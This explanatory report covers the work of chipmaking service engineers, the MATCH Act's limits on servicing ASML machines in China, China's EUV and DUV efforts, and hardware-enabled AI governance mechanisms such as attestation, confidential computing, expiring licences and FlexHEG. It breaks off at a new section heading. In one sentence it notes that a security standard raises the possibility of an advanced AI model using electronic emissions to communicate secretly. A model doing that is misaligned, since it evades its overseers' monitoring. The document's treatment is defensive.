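### What a field service engineer does

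Field service engineers install, calibrate and repair chipmaking machines inside customers' fabs. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at fabs to do this work, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

Much of the job is preventive maintenance. The engineer stops a machine at a planned time, cleans it, and replaces parts that are likely to fail soon. In a DUV scanner, the laser that supplies the light wears out. In an etching machine, the charged gas gradually eats away the parts around the wafer. EUV machines make light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Some of the tin ends up on a nearby mirror, which engineers then have to clean or replace.

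The machine must then print as accurately as it did before. The engineer exposes test wafers, measures where the patterns landed, and adjusts the machine until the errors are small enough. Its output also has to match that of the fab's other scanners, because different machines may print successive layers of one wafer. A software update can change a scanner's behaviour too, so the engineer installs it during a planned stop and repeats the measurements. When a machine breaks down, the engineer reads its logs, replaces the part most likely to be at fault, and calls specialists at headquarters if that doesn't work.

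A fab depends on this work every day because its scanners are expensive and every wafer has to return to them many times. Suppose a scanner exposes 250 wafers an hour and a finished wafer needs 40 exposures. An eight-hour breakdown then loses 2,000 exposures, enough for 50 finished wafers, or 2,750 large processor dies at 55 usable dies per wafer. The fab can recover some of the loss if its other scanners have time to spare, but a busy fab may have none. A machine that keeps running slightly out of adjustment can do more harm than a breakdown, because it may spoil many wafers before an inspection shows the problem.

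At TSMC or SK Hynix, a good service engineer speeds up the growth of compute, much as a good yield engineer does. The job more directly affects who gets chips when a government wants to slow a fab that has already bought its machines.

### What the MATCH Act would change

American toolmakers, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are not allowed to service machines at fabs in China that make advanced chips. According to ChinaTalk, Dutch and Japanese companies still are, even when their governments would no longer let them sell the same machine to that fab. Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in Congress in April 2026 to end this difference.

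The bill's terms have changed as it has moved through Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) sets out a version from late April. Officials would have 90 days to list "chokepoint" equipment, meaning equipment that China cannot mass-produce to a standard comparable with the market leader's. They would also list the most important Chinese facilities, including fabs for advanced chips and the plants of Chinese toolmakers. Selling chokepoint equipment to almost any buyer in China would require a licence, which officials would normally refuse. Fabs in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt while they remained foreign-owned.

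American diplomats would first ask the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt equivalent rules. If a country did not, the United States would apply its own rules to that country's exports. It would claim authority over any foreign machine containing even a trace of controlled American content, or chips presumably made with American technology. That covers practically every advanced tool. According to ChinaTalk, a company that disobeyed could be fined, have its assets seized and lose access to American technology.

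The House text would require a licence for servicing equipment at a listed facility, whether the engineer is in the fab or working remotely. Servicing includes repairs as well as installation, calibration, testing, software updates, training, troubleshooting and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance".

It is less clear how often officials would grant a licence. The Senate bill would require them to refuse as a matter of policy, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The House bill's clause requiring a licence for servicing does not specify how officials should decide, though a clause on reporting might imply that they should normally refuse. In early December 2026, as congressional leaders agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher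 curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that negotiators had softened the terms so that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. Under those terms, licensing officials at BIS would largely decide whether an ASML engineer could repair a scanner at SMIC.

News reports also give different figures for how long allies would have to change their rules. Both bills originally set a deadline of 150 days, and some articles still give that figure. The House committee extended its deadline to 240 days, the "eight months" reported in the Hindustan Times. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter opposed to the measure, compares the House deadline with the one in the Senate's amendment to the defence bill.

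| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 60 days | 90 days |
| Longest possible wait | 300 days | 240 days |

The Senate version could therefore also take eight months if officials used the whole extension. Either way, Chinese fabs would have at least five months to stock up on parts.

ChinaTalk suggests that the Act would make the current controls almost permanent, because no future president could withdraw them alone. But the House version would expire after five years.

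### How many machines are in China?

Estimates of the number of machines at stake range from about 340 to about 1,400. The larger number covers all ASML systems in China, including older scanners that cannot print fine patterns and machines that only take measurements.

The Hindustan Times gives the smaller number as "at least 340 DUV machines", more than double the total at the end of 2023. VietTimes gives 343 from ASML. Neither specifies immersion machines, but the prices suggest they are. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that Chinese buyers spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. If they bought about 170 machines, they paid roughly $76 million for each, which is about the price of an immersion scanner and several times the price of most other DUV scanners.

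The figure of 340 is therefore the better guide to how much fine-pattern lithography China has. It still overstates the number of scanners that make AI chips, because many of the 340 make memory or ordinary processors. It also leaves out the listed fabs' etching, deposition and inspection machines, whose servicing the Act would restrict too.

### Would advanced fabs stop without foreign service?

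Supporters of the Act say that China's fabs depend on foreign tools. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without them "China can't make their own chips". According to ChinaTalk, some experts think that ending all service would make every affected machine unusable within a year. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives a milder prediction, that yields would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months, but does not name a source for it.

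Most of the people who do the work would still be in China, which weakens these predictions. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers for China locally, and toolmakers often also use subcontractors. ChinaTalk argues that if the foreign companies left, Chinese fabs could hire the same engineers at higher pay. The fabs would lose the specialists who fly in from the Netherlands for unusual repairs, and probably also the help that local engineers get from headquarters.

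Parts would be harder to replace than people. The lasers in ASML's DUV scanners come mainly from Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton in Japan. ChinaTalk found the bill too vague to tell whether these companies could keep supplying a fab that ASML could no longer service. The House text suggests they could not, at least if officials enforced it strictly, because it bars almost all covered goods from listed facilities and mentions DUV light sources as possible chokepoint items. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply Chinese lasers instead, and unauthorised dealers already sell copied parts for many kinds of machine. Fabs could also take parts from spare scanners. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+.

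American toolmakers have already lost the right to service machines at China's advanced fabs, and SMIC still makes Huawei's processors. This is some evidence of what would happen if the fabs lost all foreign service, but they have kept their Dutch and Japanese help, and the American companies mostly make kinds of machine that China can partly replace. ChinaTalk puts Chinese etching and deposition tools at or near the standard that advanced chips require. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers made more than 25% of chipmaking tool sales in China in 2026, up from less than 10% in 2021. China is much less able to replace foreign lithography machines.

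Fabs' output would probably decline slowly rather than stop, but the decline could still be severe. For example, if a fab's yield fell from 40% to 30% and its scanners were available 70% of the time instead of 90%, it would make about 42% fewer good dies. Lines that rely on repeated exposure would probably suffer most, because they tolerate the least error. How far output fell would depend on how quickly Chinese companies could replace lasers and optical parts, and nobody outside those companies has good evidence about that.

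An end to service could also help China's own toolmakers. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran, told the Hindustan Times that ASML's machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to build scanners. Aishengna could then hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study the data stored in them. Chinese companies can already do some of this, but a scanner's owner has good reason to leave it intact as long as ASML keeps servicing it.

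### What the Dutch government and ASML say

The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing in November 2026 that his government's focus was on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed," Zhang reported. The government objects chiefly to American rules that would govern what Dutch companies export from the Netherlands, and it prefers to decide licences case by case. The European Commission has also called on Congress to drop the bill.

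The dispute is about both what China should have and who decides. The Dutch have barred sales of EUV machines to China since 2019 and sales of the best DUV machines since 2023. In 2024 they also took over licensing of two slightly older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from the United States. Amuse on X cites this as evidence that persuasion works without a legal deadline. Supporters of the Act answer that American companies have already given up service work in China while their foreign competitors have kept it.

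ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML also has a lot of money at stake, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. IO+ reported in November that Dassen expected a full ban on servicing to cut revenue by 14–15%. That estimate probably includes lost machine sales, because an October IO+ article put servicing alone at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, or about 3–4% of ASML's revenue.

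John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, thinks ASML will lose this business anyway. He told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, as quoted by IO+, that China was bound to develop its own toolmakers with the help of ASML's scanners and "ultimately push ASML and others out of the market". China began work on its own scanners long before the Act. The questions are how far that work has got and whether the Act would speed it up.

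### A Chinese EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project said that a team of former ASML engineers had finished it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. After failing to match that size, the team made the prototype much larger to get more power.

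The Chinese prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. Its main weakness was its optics. ASML's machines use mirrors that the German company Zeiss takes months to make, and the team had struggled to obtain anything comparable. An institute in Changchun had fed the light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of work.

The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers. Some parts came from older ASML machines or from second-hand dealers, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. The prototype also contained restricted components from Nikon and Canon, according to Reuters' sources. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera filmed each desk, and anyone who reassembled a component successfully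 received a bonus.

Reuters' sources thought that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the recruits from ASML. Many were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired, so they knew a great deal and had fewer professional ties to hold them back. One was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. In the laboratory, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Government documents show that since 2019 China has offered semiconductor experts working abroad bonuses starting at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–$700,000) and help buying a home. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, now leads a team in Shanghai that applied for eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

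ASML can do only a limited amount about this. It gives only selected employees access to its EUV knowledge, and its contracts require them to keep its secrets after they leave. But European privacy law makes former employees hard to track, and courts in one country have little power over someone who has moved to another. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it had accused of stealing trade secrets. He declared bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continued to work in Beijing with government support. Reuters could not establish whether ASML had taken legal action against anyone on the Shenzhen project.

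The Chinese government aimed to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips in 2019. China would take less than a third of that time even if it finished in 2030. Jeff Koch of the research firm SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China's success was only a matter of time because it could learn from machines that already work. He said it would be meaningful progress if the light source had enough power, ran reliably and did not produce too much contamination. Reuters' sources did not show that the prototype met any of those conditions or could align one layer of a chip accurately with the next.

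The account comes mainly from a few anonymous sources, although patent filings, government documents and auction listings support parts of it. As of July 2026, Reuters still described the machine as years from production.

### Home-made DUV machines

China has made more progress with DUV. In July 2026, Potkin reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that Aishengna had begun mass-producing immersion scanners. The state-owned company was founded in 2023 and has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital. According to Potkin's source, it has absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, an established Chinese scanner maker, and from Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked start-up that had begun testing a prototype in 2025.

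The technology news site The Information reported that Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong were to receive the first ones. If Aishengna kept to this plan and its scanners were as good as ASML's, the 25 machines would add about 7% to the roughly 340 already in China.

Potkin's source said that the Chinese scanner needed more testing and was still far from matching ASML's competing models. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that making a handful of scanners is different from making ones that a fab can use for mass production, where yield, alignment between layers, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers all matter. Potkin's report gave no measurements of these, and no evidence that a fab had sold a chip made on one of the new machines. In December 2026, VietTimes still put China's production capacity at about five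 DUV machines a year.

A scanner that is too slow or unreliable for mass production could still help China if foreign companies stopped servicing its ASML machines. The scanner's makers would have engineers who understood immersion lithography, and they might be able to adapt their suppliers' lasers, lenses and moving stages to ASML's machines. Aishengna's most useful contribution over the next few years may therefore be to keep China's existing ASML scanners running.

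## What do security engineers build into an AI chip?

Security engineers affect what a finished AI chip can prove to an outsider and what its owner can do with it, whereas engineers in fabs and at toolmakers mostly affect how many chips exist. Nvidia's current chips can already prove which firmware they run, and can hide a customer's model from the company that owns the data centre. Researchers have proposed chips that would also enforce a licence, limit the size of a cluster, or let rival states check each other's promises. None of these proposals has become a product, mainly because the security would have to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, which might be a government.

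### How a chip proves what it is

Before an AI developer sends its model's weights to rented chips in another country, it may want evidence that they are genuine Nvidia chips with unmodified firmware, and not a program imitating them. Attestation can provide this evidence. It relies on the root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its secret keys and starts before everything else.

A security architect lists what the chip has to protect, who might attack it and with what resources, then decides which circuits and code belong in the root of trust. The root of trust should be as small as possible, because a mistake there undermines every other check.

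Circuit designers equip each chip to hold its own pair of keys. The private key, which should never leave the chip, creates digital signatures. The public key lets anyone check those signatures but not create new ones. If many chips shared one private key, a thief who extracted it could imitate them all. Some chips generate their private key at the factory from random electrical noise. For others, factory equipment writes the key into fuses, tiny links that a current changes permanently. Nvidia's H100 has keys fused in at manufacture, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a computer engineer's survey of 20 mechanisms. The maker also signs a certificate for each chip, a short file stating that the chip's public key belongs to a genuine product.

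When the chip powers on, the root of trust runs code that nobody can change after manufacture. This code checks the maker's signature on the next piece of firmware and starts it only if the signature is valid. That piece checks the one after it, and so on, in a process called secure boot. Firmware engineers write these programs. They also make the chip store the lowest firmware version it may run, so an owner cannot go back to an old version with a known flaw.

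Meanwhile the chip keeps a record of what it has started. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string that changes completely if one character of the file changes:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next piece of firmware)

A change to any piece therefore produces a different final record.

The verifier, in this case the developer, now sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs this number together with its record and sends back the result. An impostor who saved a genuine chip's answer from last week can't reuse it, because it contains last week's number. A 256-bit number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a repeat will practically never happen.

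The verifier's software uses the maker's public key to check the certificate and the chip's public key to check the answer. It then compares the record with the maker's list of approved firmware and checks that the maker has not withdrawn the certificate. If every check passes, the developer sends the key that unlocks the weights. Cryptographers design this exchange and choose its algorithms. Designers build some of these algorithms into circuits, so replacing one that became unsafe might require new hardware.

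Physical-security testers attack sample chips in a laboratory before the chip goes on sale. They try to extract keys or run unapproved firmware, and report how much equipment, skill and time each attempt took. Designers can then start by fixing the weaknesses that are easiest to exploit.

Attestation shows only that the maker vouches for a chip and its firmware. The firmware may still have flaws, the customer may still be doing something dangerous, and the maker may be dishonest. An American developer may trust Nvidia, but the Chinese government probably won't.

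Large customers can influence these features if they ask early enough. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which is meant for developers who expect attacks by states, tells buyers to write a root of trust, attestation, encrypted links between chips and tamper protection into their contracts. Buyers have to add these requirements before tapeout, when the designers send the finished design to the fab. After tapeout, firmware engineers can still improve the chip through updates, but changes to its circuits have to wait for the next generation.

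### Confidential computing

Encryption normally protects data in storage and as it crosses a network. But a chip has to decrypt the data to work on it, and anyone who controls the machine may then be able to copy it. Confidential computing reduces this risk by running the work in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that the data centre's own software cannot read or alter. Before the work starts, the machine has to pass a check called attestation. On Nvidia's system, the verifier checks both the GPU and the ordinary processor that manages it, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the checks succeed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

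The first version, on the H100, encrypted data travelling between the GPU and the managing processor but left the GPU's high-bandwidth memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains. Customers who wanted protection across several H100s had to send their data through the managing processors, which is much slower. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B300, encrypts the direct links. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* lists users' prompts and the model's weights, answers and intermediate results among the data the system protects.

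Ansari's April 2026 survey still called the lack of multi-GPU support the central limitation. Blackwell has removed part of that limitation, but a frontier training run uses thousands of servers, and the direct links usually connect only the GPUs in one server or rack. Data going further needs separate protection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon was working on network cards that would encrypt all traffic between its servers.

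For AI safety, the most immediate benefit is that model weights become harder to steal. A hacker or dishonest employee who takes over a server's main software should find only encrypted data. The same technology could also let an auditor run a secret test on a developer's secret model. The chip would release only the score, with a signed statement that the agreed program had produced it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that two start-ups, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are developing software that uses these environments to keep a credible record of how a developer trained a model.

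Confidential computing can also hide misuse, because the cloud company can see less of what its customers are doing. A customer who rents chips to plan a cyberattack gets the same privacy as a hospital. The designers of an auditing system would have to decide what customers must reveal about their work.

Outsiders are still learning how well Nvidia's version works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) set out to explain its inner workings so that other researchers could test its security. Researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in similar environments on ordinary processors, so AI chips probably have some too.

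### When the owner is the attacker

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a mechanism that enforces a rule has to protect the chip from its owner, which commercial security features seldom do. The report sorts the possible settings by how much attackers would spend and how much they would care about secrecy. Some attackers would spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. Others would spend a lot but still want to keep the attack secret. The most dangerous would spend heavily and not care who found out.

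A state that owns the chips can belong to this last group. It can buy thousands of them, destroy many for practice, and use the microscopes and failure-analysis skills of its own chip industry. It has no police to fear, and it may have people inside the companies that design or make the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) takes a secret, billion-dollar private project as its main adversary and treats protection from a state as a more ambitious goal.

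Engineers can address tampering in several ways. A tamper-resistant chip makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, though perhaps not for a state. An attack on a tamper-evident chip may succeed, but it leaves a mark that an inspector can find quickly. Engineers can also add a tamper response, which deletes the chip's keys or permanently disables the chip when sensors detect an intrusion.

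Tamper evidence is often enough to check what a state has already done, because a violation that matters would involve many chips. If a state had opened 5% of its chips, inspectors who examined 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If it had opened 1%, they would need to examine about 300 for the same chance. Ansari argues for this standard and compares it with nuclear inspections, which aim to expose cheating rather than make it impossible. But the standard works only if inspectors can choose the chips and the state cares about being caught. Petrie and Aarne explain that the enclosure also needs a tamper response to enforce a promise about future use, since a state that had decided to break the promise openly could ignore the inspectors.

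Building such an enclosure for an AI chip is difficult. Manufacturers already protect small security devices with a fine mesh of wires that detects intrusions. Researchers have also tried filling an enclosure with radio waves and watching for changes in how the waves reflect. But much of this research was on smart cards and other low-power chips. An AI chip uses hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to let out a lot of heat without leaving an opening for tools. Technicians also need to replace broken parts, and the sensors have to keep working during shipment and power cuts.

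False alarms could also make the system unusable. If each enclosure gave one false alarm in a hundred years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. An operator might accept this if each alarm only alerted an inspector, but not if it destroyed the chip.

Other protection goes around the chip. Electronics give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the SL5 standard requires shielded racks in its most secure areas. The shielding must cut the signals' power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The standard also raises the possibility that an advanced AI model could use these emissions to communicate secretly.

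### What exists and what is only a proposal

Ansari rated each mechanism by how close it was to being used, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. In the table below, "needs research" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype that governments could rely on. "Speculative" means there is no clear plan for building it.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Closest thing that exists |
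|---|---|---|
| Proof of what work a chip did | Needs research | Confidential computing on Nvidia's chips |
| A trustworthy count of a chip's operations | Needs research | The H100's performance counters, made for finding faults |
| Licences that expire | Needs research | Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor functions for a fee |
| Limits on cluster size, built into chips | Speculative | Encrypted links between Blackwell chips |
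| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Needs research | A prototype that measures a chip's power use |
| Approval by several states before a large training run | Speculative | No prototype |

The ratings rely on published work, so they would miss anything chipmakers have built in private. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) likewise describes mechanisms to enforce rules as still mostly policy ideas rather than designs engineers could build, and notes that most proposals target people who should not have a chip. It proposes a chip that runs AI at full speed until the operator needs to slow it down because the model itself has become the threat. Of the proposals here, this one addresses loss of control most directly.

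### Licences that expire

A chip with an expiring licence would do a fixed amount of work and then slow down or stop until its owner renewed the licence. If smugglers diverted the chip, the authority that issued licences could refuse to renew its licence. A regulator could also make renewal depend on evidence that the owner had followed safety rules.

The chip would need a meter. O'Gara and colleagues discuss several things it could count, including operations, energy and data moved. James Petrie, who designed the scheme in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, prefers clock cycles because they are easy to count. Clock cycles are the regular ticks that time a chip's work. On a chip running at two billion cycles a second, a licence for 5.2 × 10¹⁵ cycles would last about 30 days of continuous use.

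Each licence would carry the issuer's signature, the chip's identity number and a serial number. The chip would check the signature with a public key stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. The identity number would stop an owner from using one licence on many chips, and the serial number would stop anyone from using the same licence twice.

In one proposal Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence would run at 1% of its normal speed, so a 90-day training run would take almost 25 years. Petrie's design would place thousands of small security blocks around the chip, each able to stop an essential circuit, so an attacker would have to defeat many blocks rather than one. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

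Chip area is therefore not the main obstacle. Engineers have to build a meter that the owner cannot reset, protect the stored identity and keys, and make sure the chip cannot work normally with the licensing circuits disabled. The H100's existing counters would be the cheapest starting point, but Ansari considers them the weakest option because ordinary firmware can reach them. Operators also need a way to deliver licences to data centres kept offline for security reasons. The issuer has to guard its signing key, since anyone who stole it could license every chip.

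Ansari cites an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips without the features would remain in use in the meantime. If the world's computing power doubled every year, nobody retired any old chips, and every new chip had the features from a certain date, half of all computing power would still lack them after one year, and an eighth after three years.

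Some politicians want to start sooner. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to check their licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). He earlier told Reuters about a plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Foster also supports the Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the defence bill. That act would help officials find diverted chips but not disable them.

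### Limits on connecting chips

A cap on high-speed connections, meant to prevent frontier training, could still let a buyer run models or do scientific work. The cap could also help an inspector confirm how many chips a training run used.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit connections between chips. In the first, the manufacturer groups chips into a fixed set, and each chip can exchange data quickly only with others in the set. In the second, every chip checks the cryptographic identity of its neighbours and connects to no more than a permitted number, which a regulator could raise or lower. The fixed set is simpler, but it makes broken chips harder to replace. The adjustable limit allows repairs and can suit different kinds of customer, but an attacker might try to change it.

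American officials have raised the idea of limiting a chip's communication outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte a second. The H100's direct links can carry about 900 gigabytes a second. At 1 gigabyte a second, sending a terabyte would take about 17 minutes instead of about a second. If a training method needed that exchange after every ten-second step, the chips would spend 99% of their time waiting.

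The main obstacle is that training methods are changing. If the groups exchanged the same terabyte only once every 500 steps, they would work for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 1,000, losing much less time. Start-ups have already used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, according to Ansari. Frontier models are far larger, so these projects do not prove that the limits would fail. But nobody has published a careful estimate of a speed that would prevent frontier training without affecting other large computing jobs.

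Engineers also have to decide where to enforce the limit. A chip may have information only about its immediate neighbours, while the software that tracks the whole cluster belongs to the owner. O'Gara and colleagues suggested encrypting all the links, so that a chip could join only if it received the right key. Blackwell has since introduced this encryption for other reasons. There is still no secure way to issue keys according to a rule, count the chips in a cluster and replace broken ones.

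### Guarantees that rivals could trust

Licences and cluster limits each enforce a rule chosen in advance. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would be programmable, so governments could agree on new rules as AI changed. Petrie and colleagues developed the idea in a report for ARIA, a British government research agency. The original concept came from David "davidad" Dalrymple, a co-author of the report.

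Each AI chip, or a small group of them, would sit inside a secure enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through this processor on the way in or out, so it could sign a statement about the work without revealing the work. Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. The processors in each data centre would count the operations that went into each model and combine their totals, and the other state would learn only that the result was below the limit. With 100,000 chips each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, a run would take about 116 days to reach the limit. The system would therefore have to keep an accurate count for months, even if the developer moved the model between clusters.

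The same hardware could prove that a model had taken a safety test, or let a developer send abroad a model that would run only on approved chips and with its safeguards in place. It could also block work that broke the rules. The states could require the chips to receive a firmware update signed by several governments every few months to keep running.

Petrie and colleagues hope this would make states less afraid that a rival was cheating, and so less inclined to race. In their simple model, an agreement could survive if cheating gave a state no more than a 75% chance of winning, uncontrolled development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was not much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. As a rough calculation, if keeping the agreement is worth 1 and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so a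 state gains almost nothing from it. If quicker detection reduced the chance of winning to 60%, cheating would be worth 0.81. A government that thought the danger was much smaller, or victory much more valuable, might still cheat.

Time is a serious obstacle. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne's goal was large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimate that adding the system to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chipmakers started in January 2027, older chips would stop being useful for that work between late 2030 and late 2034.

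Engineers might save time by adding the guarantee processor to existing servers, perhaps by replacing the card that connects a server to the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also favours a separate processor at first, because making a small new chip trustworthy is easier than doing the same for every high-performance AI chip. But an attacker could more easily separate an added processor from the AI chip, so the enclosure would matter more.

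Parts of the system are still missing, including an enclosure that can cool a modern AI chip, a guarantee processor that outsiders can audit, and software that turns a stream of data into a reliable statement about a training run. Open designs for roots of trust, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, could be a starting point for the processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the system should normally add no more than 1–2% to the cost of computing, or about 5% if regulations required it.

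Rival states would also have to trust the same device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the series, considers whether they should examine an existing design together, create a new one, or use separate designs from each side. Each state would have to check the chips as well as the design, since a factory could add hidden malicious circuits.

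FlexHEG devices are better suited to enforcing rules about measurable features of training, such as its size or the tests a developer ran, than to enforcing a general ban on misuse. Even a perfect device could not detect its user's intent. A search for security holes, for example, looks much the same whether the user wants to repair them or break in.

### Objections and replies

Every added feature gives attackers another possible way into the chip. A remote off-switch would be especially attractive to them, because one mistake or stolen key might stop many chips at once. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely, and would let outsiders inspect the whole design. This addresses the security concern well for a device that only verifies claims, but less well for licences, which are useful only if somebody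 can prevent a chip from working.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They did not put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. The reported assurance is also weak evidence that Nvidia could build licences or FlexHEG, which are much harder to build. The Act might not require a new chip feature, because the March 2026 version would allow the Commerce Department to choose on-site audits instead (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

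**Surveillance.** A chip that reports on its owner's work could reveal trade secrets, private data or military plans. O'Gara and colleagues compare this with the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed for telephones in the 1990s with a way for the government to listen in. Objections to its privacy risks and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that leaks, or just the fear of them, could make AI developers compete harder.

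Their answer is to monitor only large groups of the most powerful AI chips and to report as little as possible. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so such a rule would leave nearly all other devices alone. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, rules out covert surveillance channels in the design. These limits would protect most computer owners, but they would be less reassuring to people who use AI through a cloud service, because their data passes through the monitored chips. For them, the important safeguard is outside experts' ability to confirm that the chip reports only the agreed facts.

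**Abuse by governments.** A government that controlled licences could switch off a foreign country's AI in a trade dispute, or a domestic critic's. For this reason, Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political. Petrie and colleagues reply that the system could require several states to approve every rule, and that a system which only verifies claims gives no government new power to coerce. They also argue that determined states can already carry out extensive surveillance, but that is a reason to limit their powers rather than add to them. Shared control would be a stronger protection, although nobody has worked out in detail who would hold the keys or what would happen if one government stopped cooperating.

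**Lost sales.** Foreign customers may avoid chips they think the American government can control. In 2025, Chinese regulators complained that Nvidia could track and disable its chips, which threatened sales of its H20 (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia has since told investors to expect no revenue from China, although Eastland reported that it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. The larger risk may now be in other countries, where buyers can choose between American chips and a growing number of Chinese ones.

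O'Gara and colleagues argue that verification could increase sales if it led officials to allow exports they would otherwise block. This has mattered more since the United States tightened its rules for Southeast Asia in November 2026. In June, Huizenga (2026), a Republican congressman, proposed that the Commerce Department develop incentives for chipmakers to adopt such mechanisms. Nvidia has said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It has made no similar public commitment on licences or cluster limits. A chipmaker has little commercial reason to add them unless a government requires them or offers market access in return.

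## How do engineers check that hardware has not been tampered with?

The security features of an AI chip are useful only if the chip that reaches the data centre is the one its designers intended. Somebody who altered the chip on the way could make it leak its keys or sign a false attestation. Engineers look for such changes by proving facts about designs, measuring and photographing chips, signing firmware, and tracking parts from the factory to the server rack. They can check firmware and circuit boards fairly well. But nobody can yet show that a finished processor with tens of billions of transistors contains nothing extra, so its buyer still has to trust the companies that designed and made it.

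### Where someone could make a change

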